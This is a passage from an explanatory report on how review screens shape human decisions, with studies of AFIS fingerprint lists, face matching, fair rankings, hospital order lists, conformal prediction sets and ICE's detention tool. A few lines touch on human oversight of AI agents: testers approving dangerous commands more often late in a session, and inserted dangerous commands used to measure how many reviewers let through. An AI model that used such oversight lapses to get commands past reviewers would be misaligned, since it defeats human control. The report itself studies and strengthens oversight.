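In the model, position affects only whether the reviewer opens an application. If she also trusts the ranking, she may judge the same applicant more suitable at the top of the list than at the bottom. Requiring her to open every application would then remove only part of the effect of position.

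### Fingerprint examiners and a moved match

Fingerprint laboratories require some examiners to look at everything on a list, which makes it possible to test that assumption. An examiner can search a database for matches to a crime scene mark using an Automated Fingerprint Identification System (AFIS), which lists the most similar prints in order. The examiner then decides whether any of them matches. *Quantified Assessment of AFIS Contextual Information on Accuracy and Reliability* (Dror and Wertheim, 2011) describes three experiments on these lists. Dror, Wertheim and colleagues (2012) later published a journal article on the same question, *Impact of Human-Technology Cooperation and Distributed Cognition in Forensic Science*.

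In the first experiment, 23 qualified examiners received the lists as part of their normal casework and did not know they were in a study. Each examined 160 marks of medium or low quality, with 10 or 20 candidate prints per mark. The researchers left the true match out of most lists, as happens in real searches. In the other lists, they put it in one of four positions, and the position of the same match varied between examiners. Examiners had to compare every print on a list, even after finding a match.

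| Position of the true match | Wrongly excluded or called inconclusive |
|---|---|
| Top | 26.2% |
| Near the top | 28.3% |
| Near the bottom | 31.3% |
| Bottom | 26.3% |

These differences were not statistically significant, as the examination model predicts when a rule ensures that every option is looked at, whatever its position.

Examiners spent longer on the match when it was at the top of the list. In quick comparisons, they were more likely to miss a match lower down than one at the top. But examiners set their own pace, so the quick comparisons may have differed from slower ones in other ways. The third experiment moved the match again and found no significant overall effect of position on misses or time. The report's abstract states the effect more firmly than these results justify.

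*Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* cites the extra time fingerprint examiners spend on the prints at the top of a list as automation bias. It could also be a sensible use of limited time, because when a real search finds the right print, that print is usually first on the list.

Wrong identifications are more worrying. Examiners made 49 in the first experiment, mostly from the first two positions on the list. Dror and Wertheim think that 37 of these may have been misclicks, because the examiner had reported more than one match on the same list. The other 12 were also concentrated near the top of the list.

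The top positions also held the most similar prints, since the researchers had moved only the true match. Dror and Wertheim reply that similarity can't explain the pattern because some errors occurred on lists that included the true match. This argument is weak because a close lookalike can fool an examiner whether or not the true match is further down. Their second experiment offers better evidence. They shuffled some of the lists, and the 31 wrong identifications still tended to be near the top, but the analysis combined shuffled and unshuffled lists, so it does not fully separate position from similarity.

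These errors may do more damage in laboratories that let examiners stop once they have identified someone. On the 20-print lists that included the true match, examiners made four wrong identifications. Each time, the true match was below the print they chose, so an examiner who stopped at the wrong print would not have reached it.

Dror and Wertheim do not yet recommend shuffling every list, though they point out that laboratories could easily do it. Shuffling would remove the influence of position, but it would also discard the software's usually accurate information about which print to check first.

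### Lists full of lookalikes

Which prints or faces the software lists can make the reviewer's task harder, regardless of their order. Suppose one unrelated print in a million is similar enough to fool an examiner. If police compare a mark with one innocent suspect's print, the risk of a wrong match is one in a million. If they search ten million prints, they can expect to find about ten that similar, and the software will put them on the list.

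In 2004 the FBI wrongly linked a lawyer, Brandon Mayfield, to the Madrid train bombings after searching a very large database and finding that his fingerprint was unusually similar to one from the case. *Toward better AFIS practice and process in the forensic fingerprint environment* calls this the first error related to an automated fingerprint identification system (AFIS) to be reported on a global scale.

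White, Dunn and colleagues (2015), in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, measured how well people check lists of similar faces selected by software. The Australian passport office uses this software to compare each applicant's photograph with existing passport photographs, to catch people applying under a second name. Staff then check the eight most similar faces. In the experiment, half the lists included an older photograph of the applicant. Participants had 18 seconds to pick it out or say that it was not there.

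| Group | Correct |
|---|---|
| 48 students and members of the public | 47.6% |
| 24 passport officers who check such lists at work | 48.1% |
| 7 specialist facial examiners | 69.1% |

Someone who answered "not there" every time would have scored 50% without catching any fraud. The time limit was probably not the main problem, because students in an earlier experiment without one scored between 39% and 45%, depending on the applicant's age. More experienced officers did no better than newer ones. The specialists were less likely to pick a wrong face, but they missed as many true matches as everyone else.

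White and colleagues randomised the positions of the faces, so these results concern which faces were listed, not their order. The size of the database may also matter. Participants were correct more often with non-Caucasian applicants (52.3%) than with Caucasian ones (48.1%), the reverse of what similar studies have found. White and colleagues suggest that the software found closer lookalikes for Caucasian applicants because about three-quarters of Australian passport holders are Caucasian. They had not planned this comparison, so the finding is tentative.

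*Improving face identification with specialist teams*, a later study with the same kind of task, looks at how to choose the staff who review these lists. A designer could instead shorten the lists by requiring greater similarity, as British police briefly did, but this would remove true matches along with lookalikes. *Toward better AFIS practice and process* argues that safeguards against missed matches are also needed, because an offender the police fail to identify may commit more crimes.

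### Ranked job applicants

Some hiring platforms rank candidates so that women or minorities do not all end up at the bottom. Designers had tested these "fair" rankings mainly by simulating clicks on search results. *Does Fair Ranking Improve Minority Outcomes?* (Sühr, Hilgard and Lakkaraju, 2020) tested one on 1,079 online workers who acted as employers.

Each participant chose four of ten candidates for each of three jobs: shopping, event staffing and helping someone move house. The profiles came from TaskRabbit, a platform for casual work, and each list had seven men and three women. Participants saw the candidates in TaskRabbit's order, which put most of the women in the lower half, in a random order, or in a fair order designed to give women about 42% of the places from the top down. In some versions, the researchers swapped the candidates' genders and changed nothing else.

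The fair order generally led participants to choose more candidates from the underrepresented group. It helped less in jobs where participants consistently preferred one gender, and more when the two groups had similar profiles. In one list where the profiles differed, the three women had completed 41, 141 and 7 tasks, while five of the seven men had completed more than 150.

The examination model can explain both limits. Suppose a better position raises a woman's chance of being looked at from 20% to 50%. If 40% of the employers who look at her would judge her suitable, her chance of being picked rises from 8% to 20%. If prejudice or a thin record reduces that 40% to 10%, the same move raises her chance of being picked only from 2% to 5%.

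Some participants used the ranking in ways the model does not cover. A few chose from the bottom to give inexperienced people a chance. Others knowingly discriminated against a group in one job and made up for it in another, so an employer's fairness in one decision may be a poor predictor of their fairness in the next.

The results may not carry over to professional recruiters. The participants did not have to work with the people they chose, and all ten candidates fitted on one page without scrolling. Position might have more influence when a recruiter has hundreds of applications, because the recruiter would almost certainly not look at the last ones.

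### Options left off a list

Hospital software offers doctors lists of common orders, and a doctor who wants something else has to search for it. Hospitals have tested the effect of removing an option from these lists while keeping it available through search. The review by Raban and colleagues includes several studies of changes to the lists.

| Change to the list | Result |
|---|---|
| Removed a starch-based drip fluid | Patients receiving it each month fell from 54.1% to 3.1% |
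| Replaced combination opioids with other painkillers after caesareans | Typical opioid dose per stay fell by 75% |
| Removed three urine tests and kept one | Urine cultures fell by 46.6% |
| Removed a daily laboratory test order | Routine tests per patient per day fell from 4.99 to 4.02 |
| Added a drug to prevent stress ulcers | Patients prescribed it rose from 0% to 20% |
| Added regular paracetamol | No change from 0% |

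Most of these changes are much larger than the effects of the opioid defaults. A doctor can see a default quantity and type another, but may not think of a drug that isn't shown.

Changing the order alone was less successful. One hospital moved lactated Ringer's solution, a drip fluid, above ordinary saline in the list of options to encourage its use, but the share of patients given it fell from 17% to 4%. The researchers attributed the fall to differences between the patients treated before and after the change. Many patients had also started on a fluid in the emergency department, before the doctors in the study saw the list.

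None of these studies can reliably measure the size of the effect, because whatever led a hospital to remove an option, such as new evidence of harm, may itself have changed what doctors ordered. The reduction in use of the starch-based fluid lasted 42 months, but the studies in the other rows followed doctors for four months at most. Another hospital stopped doctors from placing a single order for repeated daily tests, which cut testing by 8.5%. Within a year, testing had returned to its earlier level, perhaps because doctors had got used to ordering each test separately.

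### Short lists with a known error rate

An AI system can make a different short list of options for each case. Prediction sets are lists that contain the right answer in a stated share of cases, such as 95%. The usual method, conformal prediction, needs only some cases with known answers and a model that gives each possible answer a probability.

Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, used 120 such cases. They scored each one as 1 minus the probability the model assigned to the right answer, so a high score means the model did badly. For a 95% list, the cut-off is the 115th smallest of the 120 scores. If that score is 0.92, the list for a new picture includes every answer with a probability of at least 0.08. A picture the model rates as 60% bear, 25% dog and 10% cat gets a list of all three, while one rated as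 97% bear gets a list with only bear.

The 95% is an average over cases like those used to set the cut-off. If lists contain the right answer for 97% of common cases and 77% of rare ones, and one case in ten is rare, the average is still 95%. A reviewer who deals mainly with rare cases would find the right answer missing from far more than 5% of lists.

Varying the length of a list of suggested answers seems to be useful. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (2024) compares prediction sets, which vary in length, with lists that always show the same number of top answers. People were more accurate with the prediction sets in all three tasks, probably because a long set signaled that the model's answer was uncertain. People using prediction sets were not always faster than people who had no help.

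A designer must also decide whether reviewers may choose an answer that is not on the list. A strict list forbids this, so a reviewer is always wrong when the right answer is missing. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets* (2024) gives the main argument for using a strict list despite this drawback. With a more lenient list, good results depend on reviewers knowing when to leave it, and people are generally poor at telling when software is wrong.

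Suppose lists contain the right answer 95% of the time. With strict lists, reviewers choose the right answer in 90% of those cases. With lenient lists, they choose it in only 87% of those cases, because they sometimes pick a wrong answer that isn't on the list. But they also find the right answer in 30% of the cases where the list omits it.

strict accuracy = 0.95 × 0.90 = 85.5%

lenient accuracy = 0.95 × 0.87 + 0.05 × 0.30 = 84.2%

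If the lists contained the right answer only 80% of the time and nothing else changed, the lenient design would be more accurate, at 75.6% compared with 72%. Strict lists are therefore better only if they include the right answer in a high share of cases, or if reviewers seldom notice when it is missing.

Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez compared strict and lenient lists of options with 2,751 online participants, who sorted distorted photographs into 16 categories. The strict version limited participants to the listed categories, while the lenient version added an "Other" option that let them choose any category. People working alone were right 76% of the time and the model 84.8%. Participants were more accurate with strict lists at every setting that performed reasonably well. The difference disappeared at settings where many lists were empty, because participants given an empty list could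 choose from all 16 categories in both versions.

Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez report that participants with lenient lists, which allowed answers not on the list, rarely gave the right answer when the list omitted it. They more often gave a wrong answer when the list included the right one. This comparison overstates the harm of leaving the list, because some of those wrong answers were also on it, and a strict rule requiring participants to choose from the list would not have prevented them. The difference in accuracy between the strict and lenient designs does not depend on this explanation.

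The researchers also wanted to find the best setting without testing every possible list on every person. Their method assumes that someone who picks the right answer from a long list would also have picked it from a shorter list that still contained it, so one answer provides information about many list lengths. Nobody can check this assumption for an individual, because a person can see a picture for the first time only once. On average, people did better with shorter lists that contained the right answer, except when the pictures were easy. When the researchers scrambled participants' results to violate the assumption for every picture, accuracy at the setting chosen by the method was only 3.8% lower than at the best one.

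The experiment is good evidence for strict lists in a task where the reviewer has no more information than the software and every error is equally bad. A doctor may have information that the model lacks, such as a patient's recent travel. If the model leaves malaria off the list, a strict list prevents her from acting on that information, and the missing diagnosis may be the one that matters most. A designer could instead let reviewers choose an unlisted answer if they give a reason, but Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez did not test that.

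### Which case comes first

The examination model also applies to whole cases. If 200 referrals arrive and staff have time for 60, the order of the queue determines which 140 nobody reads. If staff do reach every case, the order still determines how tired they are when they read each one.

Fysh and Bindemann cite experiments in which people became considerably worse at spotting mismatched faces over one long session. Anthropic's testers likewise refused a smaller share of dangerous commands late in a session, although they may also have come to expect harmless requests.

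Sorting cases by risk lets reviewers see the most likely problems first, while they are still fresh. Suppose a queue of 100 cases contains 24 real problems, and the software sorts 20 of them into the first half. Suppose also that the reviewer catches 90% of the problems in the first half and 70% of those in the second.

| Order of the queue | Problems caught, of 24 | Of the 4 that the software ranked low |
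|---|---|---|
| Highest risk first | 20.8 | 2.8 |
| Random | 19.2 | 3.2 |

Sorting cases by the software's score, highest first, helps reviewers catch more problems overall but fewer of those the software underestimated. If the software regularly underestimates one kind of case, reviewers will always see those cases late, when they are tired, even though a human check could add most there.

Sorting also changes how often a reviewer sees a real problem. White and colleagues mention an estimate that one passport application in 400 is fraudulent. Officers check an average of 60 lists a day, so each would see about one fraud every seven working days. White and colleagues also cite laboratory work in which people were worse at detecting mismatches when only 10% of cases were mismatches. Problems near the end of a sorted queue are rare and harder to recognise, so detection could fall further than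 it would from tiredness alone.

A reviewer may also compare each case with the one before. A caseworker who has just read about a child with a fractured skull might find a bruise less alarming than she otherwise would. Beck and colleagues found that the first few figures had no clear effect on later answers, but this is weak evidence about this kind of contrast because they varied the reliability of the software's output, not the seriousness of the previous case.

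None of these researchers tested a queue that software had sorted by risk, so the size of the effect of such sorting on reviewers remains uncertain. White and colleagues suggest inserting known matches into passport officers' ordinary lists to measure how many the officers miss. An agency that placed such cases at random points in a sorted queue could also measure how much a case's position affects the chance that reviewers catch the problem.

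## How far the designers of the screen decide the outcome

A department that pre-fills "refuse" on its review screen decides some of the outcomes, even though a reviewer makes the final decision and signs every case. It decides them in the sense that the same reviewers, given the same files, would have decided differently on another screen. Such outcomes are screen-dependent, which always means relative to two particular screens, because no screen is neutral. Even a blank field is a design choice, and it makes every answer take some effort.

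### Counting the outcomes that depend on a setting

Suppose reviewers refuse 62% of cases when the decision field is pre-filled with "refuse" and 50% of comparable cases when it is blank. Over 100,000 cases, pre-filling the field adds 12,000 refusals, so at least 12,000 outcomes depend on that setting.

The true number is higher if some cases move the other way. A reviewer who resents being steered might grant an application that she would have refused on a blank screen. If b is the share of cases that reviewers would refuse only on the blank screen, the share they would refuse only on the pre-filled screen must be 12 points larger, so

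screen-dependent share = (0.12 + b) + b = 0.12 + 2b

If b is 3%, 18,000 outcomes depend on the setting. We can't work out b from the two refusal rates alone. It could be as high as 38%, the share of cases that reviewers grant on the pre-filled screen, although a value that high is very unlikely for a default. At 38%, 88,000 outcomes would depend on the setting.

Splitting the cases into groups can raise the estimated minimum share of outcomes that depended on the tool's output. In the Dane County bail trial, the overall rate of cash bail gives a minimum near zero, because shifts in opposite directions offset each other. But agreement with the recommendation rose by 5.6 percentage points, so the best estimate of the minimum is 5 or 6 outcomes in every 100.

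Of the 62,000 people refused on the pre-filled screen, at least 12,000 would have succeeded on the blank one, but the count does not identify them. If nothing else is known about a case, the chance that the refusal depended on the setting is at least 12 ÷ 62, or 19%. A lawyer could not prove from this that a particular client was refused because of the screen.

A designer also can't find the combined effect of several settings by adding up the number of outcomes each one changes. If the pre-filled "refuse" changes 12,000 outcomes and a rule requiring reasons for overrides changes 8,000, many of these may be the same cases, because both settings have the most influence on reviewers who are unsure.

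### Who chooses the settings

Different people control different parts of a screen, and they leave very different records of what they chose.

| Setting | Who chose it | How others could learn of it |
|---|---|---|
| Cut-off for recommending no money bail in Kentucky | Legislature | State law |
| Minimum similarity in British police face searches | Police chiefs | Police documents that journalists reported |
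| Default of 20 opioid tablets in Wisconsin, later removed | Emergency department | No announcement to prescribers |
| Automatic checks in place of user approval in Claude Code | Vendor | Company's public announcement |

A manager who makes a small technical edit to a default can affect as many outcomes as a legislature that passes a law. The legislature has to publish its rule, and opponents can argue about it before it takes effect, but the manager's edit may leave no record except an entry in a software log.

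### A tool that stopped recommending release

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) arrests people whom the government wants to deport. For many of them, ICE officers can choose between detention and release, with or without a bond, while their cases are pending. In 2012 the Department of Homeland Security, ICE's parent department, adopted a risk classification tool for these decisions. According to Koulish and Evans (2022), in *Punishing with Impunity*, the aim was to reduce detention by limiting it to people who might flee or endanger others.

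ICE's tool rates each person's risk of flight and danger to the public, then recommends what to do. An officer and a supervisor each agree or disagree with the recommendation. In *Velesaca v. Wolf*, a 2020 federal court opinion, Judge Hellerstein recounts from the plaintiffs' complaint and data that ICE gradually shortened the list of possible recommendations.

| Period | What the tool could recommend |
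|---|---|
| From 2013 | Release, release on bond, detention, or leaving the decision to a supervisor |
| From about 2015 | Release, detention, or leaving the decision to a supervisor |
| From June 2017 | Detention, or leaving the decision to a supervisor |

The last change to ICE's risk assessment tool took effect on 5 June 2017. ICE also made the tool refer cases to supervisors two-thirds less often, after which the tool recommended detention in more than nine cases out of ten. Hausman (2025), in *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions*, compared decisions before and after that date. The share of people released, with or without a bond, fell from about 10% to about 5%. At least 5 in every 100 outcomes therefore depended on the change.

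If officers had judged each person independently, they should have overridden "detain" much more often once the tool began showing it for people it would previously have recommended releasing. They did so only slightly more often, and supervisors became more likely to overrule them when they did. Before the change, officers had overridden "release" well over half the time but had almost never overridden "detain". The tool's record does not explain this deference, since the DHS Office of Inspector General (2015) had found in February 2015 that the tool was "not effective in determining which aliens to release".

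The missing recommendation may not explain the whole fall. ICE changed the scoring at the same time, according to *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion to Enforce the Preliminary Injunction* (Belsher, Hodgson and colleagues, 2020). Lawyers who were suing ICE wrote the memorandum, but they drew on a scoring table that ICE had to hand over. Before the change, people who had entered the country unlawfully received 14 risk points if they entered after 2014, none if they entered earlier, and one if their entry date was unknown. Afterward, all of them apparently received 14 points, when 10 were enough for a "high risk" rating. Hausman could not separate the effect of the new scores from that of the new recommendations.

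ICE also emailed its field offices about the update on 6 June 2017, explaining that all the tool's recommendations would now comply with President Trump's executive orders on immigration. The department gave the press a similar reason, according to ABA Journal's *ICE risk assessment tool now only recommends 'detain'*. Some officers may have been responding to the email and would have released fewer people even with the old screen. The orders themselves can't explain a sudden drop in June, because Trump had signed them in January.

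### What happened in New York

The New York Civil Liberties Union (NYCLU), a campaign group, requested ICE's records on the tool in July 2018 and went to court to get them. The records showed a much larger fall in New York than Hausman later found nationally. NYCLU stresses that an officer now has to override the recommendation manually to release anyone.

| Cases at the New York office | Released | Bond set |
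|---|---|---|
| January 2013 to June 2017 | 16% | 13% |
| June 2017 to September 2019 | Under 2% | Under 0.1% |
| March 2022 to February 2025 | 0.8% | 0.4% |

Even among people the tool rated low risk for both flight and danger, the share detained without bond rose from 53% to over 96%. The NYCLU and The Bronx Defenders, a legal aid organisation, sued ICE in 2020, claiming that the office had a policy of releasing nobody. ICE denied this and pointed out that most of the people it arrested had criminal convictions or charges. The judge, Hellerstein, replied that ICE had not shown any sudden change around 2017 in whom it arrested. He found that the plaintiffs could probably prove the policy existed, and ordered the office not to apply stricter practices than it had before 6 June 2017.

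Nine months later, Belsher and colleagues told the court that the office was still using the altered tool, known as the RCA. An ICE official had testified that the office had changed nothing except to add a worksheet for officers to record their reasons. The two sides settled in March 2022, with ICE admitting no wrongdoing. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order of Dismissal and Settlement* (2022) left the tool as it was. ICE instead agreed to tell its New York officers that the tool could not recommend release by itself, that they could still release people, and that "The RCA is not the final decisionmaker".

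The instruction did not restore releases. In August 2025 the same judge ruled that ICE was violating the settlement and, Newsday reports, that the office had not changed its practices "in any measurable way". His order required a compliance plan and, according to The Bronx Defenders' *Federal Judge Orders ICE to Follow the Law*, extended monitoring by a day for every day that ICE failed to comply.

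Releases fell by about half nationally when the tool changed, but in New York they almost disappeared, so something besides the tool must have contributed there. The judge thought it was probably office policy. If managers wanted nearly everyone detained, restoring "release" to the screen in 2022 might have changed very few outcomes, because a setting can influence decisions only where reviewers are free to decide either way.

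The missing option also affects how outsiders judge the officers. In 2024 the department's inspector general criticised ICE for not acting consistently on the tool's recommendations. HSToday's *ICE Risk Assessment Process Not Consistent Says OIG* reports the finding that ICE released 3% of the people the tool had recommended detaining. Some of those releases may have been mistakes, but when a tool can't recommend release, an officer can free a harmless person only by acting on a referral or departing from the tool. Auditors who count departures will therefore include good decisions along with bad ones. The inspector general also found that ICE had carried out no risk assessment for 33% of the people it detained, and the tool's settings could hardly have influenced those decisions.

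### Reviewers who ignore the tool

Pennsylvania gives its judges a sentencing risk assessment tool meant to help them find people who could serve a sentence outside prison. Pruss (2023), in *Ghosting the Machine*, interviewed 23 judges and other court officials there. The judges overwhelmingly ignored the tool. Some called it "useless", and others did not know their courts were supposed to use it. An early analysis by the state's sentencing commission also found that the tool had no impact.

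This is weak evidence against the idea that designers decide outcomes, because the commission had removed most of what could have influenced a judge. After years of protests at public hearings, it stopped the tool from displaying risk scores to judges. The tool only suggested that they obtain "additional information" on low- and high-risk defendants, usually a probation officer's report. Ordering a report could take 60 days, and one judge refused to keep someone in jail for eight more weeks "because some computer program said so". In many counties, the reports also contained little that a judge couldn't learn by talking to the defendant.

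The campaigners changed the screen by getting the scores removed, which is part of the reason it had so little influence on judges. We can't tell how much the removal mattered, because nobody compared the screen with and without the scores. Judges might have ignored the scores too, since most worried about racial bias and several trusted their own experience more. Pruss attributes the screen's limited influence mainly to the organisation around the judges, including poor communication from the commission and different reporting habits in each county.

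ICE officers answer to supervisors who can overrule them, while many of these judges owe their jobs to voters. Hausman suggests that the officers' lack of independence may explain why they almost never overrode "detain". The same screen could therefore determine many outcomes in one organisation and hardly any in another, so a designer can't assume that a result from a court will hold in an agency, or vice versa.

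Reviewers have to resist a tool's recommendations almost completely before the recommendations stop changing any decisions. Kentucky judges overrode their tool's recommendation in about half of low- and moderate-risk cases, yet it still changed some of their decisions. Staff may still be giving a tool some weight even when their manager sees them override it often.

### Designers who intend nothing

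Many settings have no purpose behind them. A hospital may keep a default of 20 tablets because it came with the software, and in Allegheny County a fault displayed wrong scores that nobody had chosen. It sounds odd to say that a designer decided 12,000 cases she never thought about.

The number of decisions a default changes doesn't depend on why it was chosen. If reviewers would have decided 12,000 cases differently with a blank field, the default changed 12,000 decisions, whether the department pre-filled "refuse" to save money or a programmer needed something to put there. Intention does matter in deciding whether to blame the designer. She can hardly be at fault for an effect she had no reason to suspect, but once a test has shown her the 12,000 refusals, she is choosing to keep the setting.

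Designers may not get the outcomes they want, so the word "decide" can still mislead. Albright found that the gap between Black and white defendants widened after Kentucky introduced its single cut-off, which no one appears to have planned. In the ICE case, by contrast, the agency changed the tool to increase detention, and detention increased.

### Whose decision it is

ICE officers and their agency can both be responsible for a detention, and the fault of one need not reduce the fault of the other. Every officer who agreed with "detain" could have disagreed, so in any single case it is reasonable to hold the officer alone responsible and to treat the screen as just one of the things she took into account. But while an officer can be at fault for signing without thinking, her agency can also be at fault for giving her a screen on which it knows many officers will do so.

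Zeiser (2024), in *Owning Decisions*, separates three questions that the word "responsibility" tends to run together.

- Accountability concerns whom to blame or punish, and fairness requires that this person knew what she was doing and had control over it.
- Answerability concerns who can explain and justify the decision.
- Attributability concerns whose decision it was, in the sense of whose values it expresses.

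The answers can differ. A manager may take the blame for a decision her employee made, and a doctor may deserve blame for relying on a system whose output she can't explain.

Zeiser gives the example of a recruiter called Susan. If she read every application herself, her choice would reflect what she values in a candidate, such as specialist skills or a good work ethic. Instead, she uses software that ranks the applicants, and she can't see how it weighs experience against education or how it treats a commitment to diversity. If she follows the ranking, the choice reflects weightings she has never approved. Zeiser calls this an attributability gap, which arises when values built into a tool significantly influence the outcome and the person using it hasn't endorsed them as her own.

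The gap can exist even if the software makes no factual errors. In the bail formula, a cut-off of 10% implies that releasing someone who misbehaves is nine times as bad as jailing someone who would not have. A judge who sees only "jail" may follow an accurate risk estimate and still apply a ratio that she would have rejected. Susan also has to know what value judgments are built into the software before she can endorse them, even if they happen to match her own.

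Zeiser considers three remedies: the designer can make the tool's values visible so that the reviewer can accept or reject them, let her adjust the tool to her own values, or have it supply only facts and leave the judgement to her. The last remedy is incomplete because supplying facts also involves choices about what the software should predict, which data it should learn from and which groups it must not disadvantage. Attributability may therefore be a matter of degree.

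This account fits recommendations and cut-offs well, but it is less helpful with settings that slow the reviewer down. If she accepts a doubtful output because overriding it means writing a page of reasons, she has decided that the case isn't worth the effort, without adopting anyone else's values about it. That is her own judgement in a way, but she would have overridden the output if the form had been shorter.

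The law and agency policy are supposed to keep ICE officers and judges from deciding purely by their personal values. An agency may legitimately tell its officers to detain more people, within the law. The 2017 change seems wrong because it presented a policy as a risk assessment. Hausman suggests that agencies should make such changes as openly as any other policy change. Officers, detainees and courts could then argue about the policy itself.

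Comparing two screens shows whether a setting has a significant influence, which is half of Zeiser's test. For the other half, a department could explain the setting to its reviewers and ask whether they would stand by their decisions. If they say they would have refused those 12,000 people anyway, the comparison shows they are wrong about at least some of those cases.

### Where the law draws the line

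Several laws protect people from fully automated decisions, so they have to specify how much a human must contribute before a decision no longer counts as fully automated. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects, with exceptions such as explicit consent. Taken literally, "solely" would exclude any decision that a person signs from this protection.

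SCHUFA, a German company, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the scores to lenders. It argued that it only produced scores and that the lenders made the decisions. The EU Court of Justice rejected that argument in its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023 (case C-634/21). It held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to grant a contract. Otherwise a refused applicant could be left without an explanation, because SCHUFA would not have to give one and the lender can't explain how SCHUFA arrived at the score.

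The judgment makes the scorer's legal position depend on how the lender uses the score, including how the lender displays it, though it sets no rules for screen design. The German court that referred the case had noted that lenders refuse a loan almost every time the score is too low. This shows how often lenders' decisions agree with the score, but not how much the score influences them, since loan officers who saw only an applicant's income and debts might have refused most of the same people. To find out how strongly its loan officers draw on the score, a lender would have to hide it in some cases.

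Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them, including their interface tools, so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output and disregard or override it. The article also explicitly requires that they be able to stay aware of automation bias. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical traits, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

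These duties were due to start applying in August 2026. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law that took effect on 27 July postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for systems with listed uses such as hiring, credit and policing, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

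Experiments suggest that awareness is a weak safeguard. In the face-matching studies, labels still influenced people who had been told that some were wrong. Article 14 also seems to allow a pre-filled "refuse", or one-click acceptance like that in the Home Office's immigration tool, as long as the reviewer can override the system. The requirement for two separate checks is stronger, but if both people see the same verdict first, they may make the same mistake.

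Under the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement". Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics. Ministers can specify by regulation what counts as meaningful. The Act itself sets no specific requirements for the screen, so an agency that wants to be safe must work out for itself what a reviewer needs.

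California's privacy regulator defines human involvement in more detail. Its regulations cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, and businesses that use it for significant decisions must comply from January 2027. Human involvement takes a business outside these rules only if the person knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. The interface affects whether a reviewer can meet the first two conditions. A reviewer can't interpret an "8" without knowing whether it is a rank or a probability, and has nothing else to analyse if they can't open the file.

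The department that pre-fills "refuse" could probably satisfy all of these tests. Its reviewers may understand the output, read the files and have full authority to grant every application, yet 12,000 outcomes could still depend on that default. The legal tests mostly concern whether a reviewer can decide differently. None of these provisions requires an organisation to measure how often reviewers would have decided differently with another screen.

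### Making the influence visible

Hausman could study the ICE tool because the agency's data showed what the tool recommended, what the officer and supervisor did, and when. Most organisations could go further and store the screen's version number with every decision. A separate log would describe each version's defaults, cut-offs, wording, order of options and steps needed to override a recommendation. It would also record who approved each change and why.

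The records required by the ICE settlement can miss the important changes to the tool. Documents from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York list 21 items that ICE must report for each person, including both risk scores, the recommendation and whether the officer agreed. ICE may alter the tool and has to tell the plaintiffs' lawyers only if one of these items disappears. It could therefore change the points for a past conviction or move the cut-off for "high risk" without telling them.

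Outsiders can use a log to see when to look for an effect, but a before-and-after comparison may mix the effect of a new screen with that of a new policy or different cases. Varying the screen at random avoids this problem. Suppose the department leaves the field blank in 1,000 randomly chosen cases out of 100,000. If reviewers refuse 50% of those and 62% of the rest, the difference is 12 points, with a margin of error of about 3 points. The department could then estimate that the setting adds between about 9,000 and 15,000 refusals per 100,000 cases. The margin would be wider if only a few reviewers handled the blank cases, because reviewers' habits differ.

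This design probably understates the influence of a default, because a reviewer who sees "refuse" already filled in 99 times out of 100 may keep choosing it out of habit when the field is blank. Habit may also explain why some prescribers at the Memphis trauma centre barely changed their prescriptions after it removed its default of 20 tablets. Assigning whole offices to different screens, as the Bronx opioid trial did, reduces the problem but needs more offices and more time.

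Some people will object to experimenting on applicants. The alternative is usually to give everyone an untested screen, but the objection is serious when a wrong decision means jail or a missed cancer. In such cases, a second reviewer could judge a sample of files on the other screen without her answers taking effect, though she might be less careful because she would know they didn't count.

An organisation can vary the screen to measure how many decisions it changes, but it needs cases with known answers to tell whether those changes are improvements. It can insert wrong outputs among the real ones, intercept them before they take effect and count how many the reviewers accept, as Anthropic did with dangerous commands. The test also needs outputs known to be correct, because a screen that makes reviewers reject everything would otherwise seem to work very well.

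The inserted errors have to resemble real ones. Reviewers in the greenhouse-gas experiment caught most swapped digits but missed most accounting errors, so a test using only swapped digits would have made them look much more reliable than they were. Small tests are also imprecise. If reviewers see 100 inserted errors on each of two screens and accept 30% on one and 45% on the other, the difference is only just large enough to distinguish from chance.

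Whoever runs these tests usually also controls the screen, and may not want to publish an awkward result. ICE already had the figures on its own tool, but the public got them through a records request and a lawsuit.
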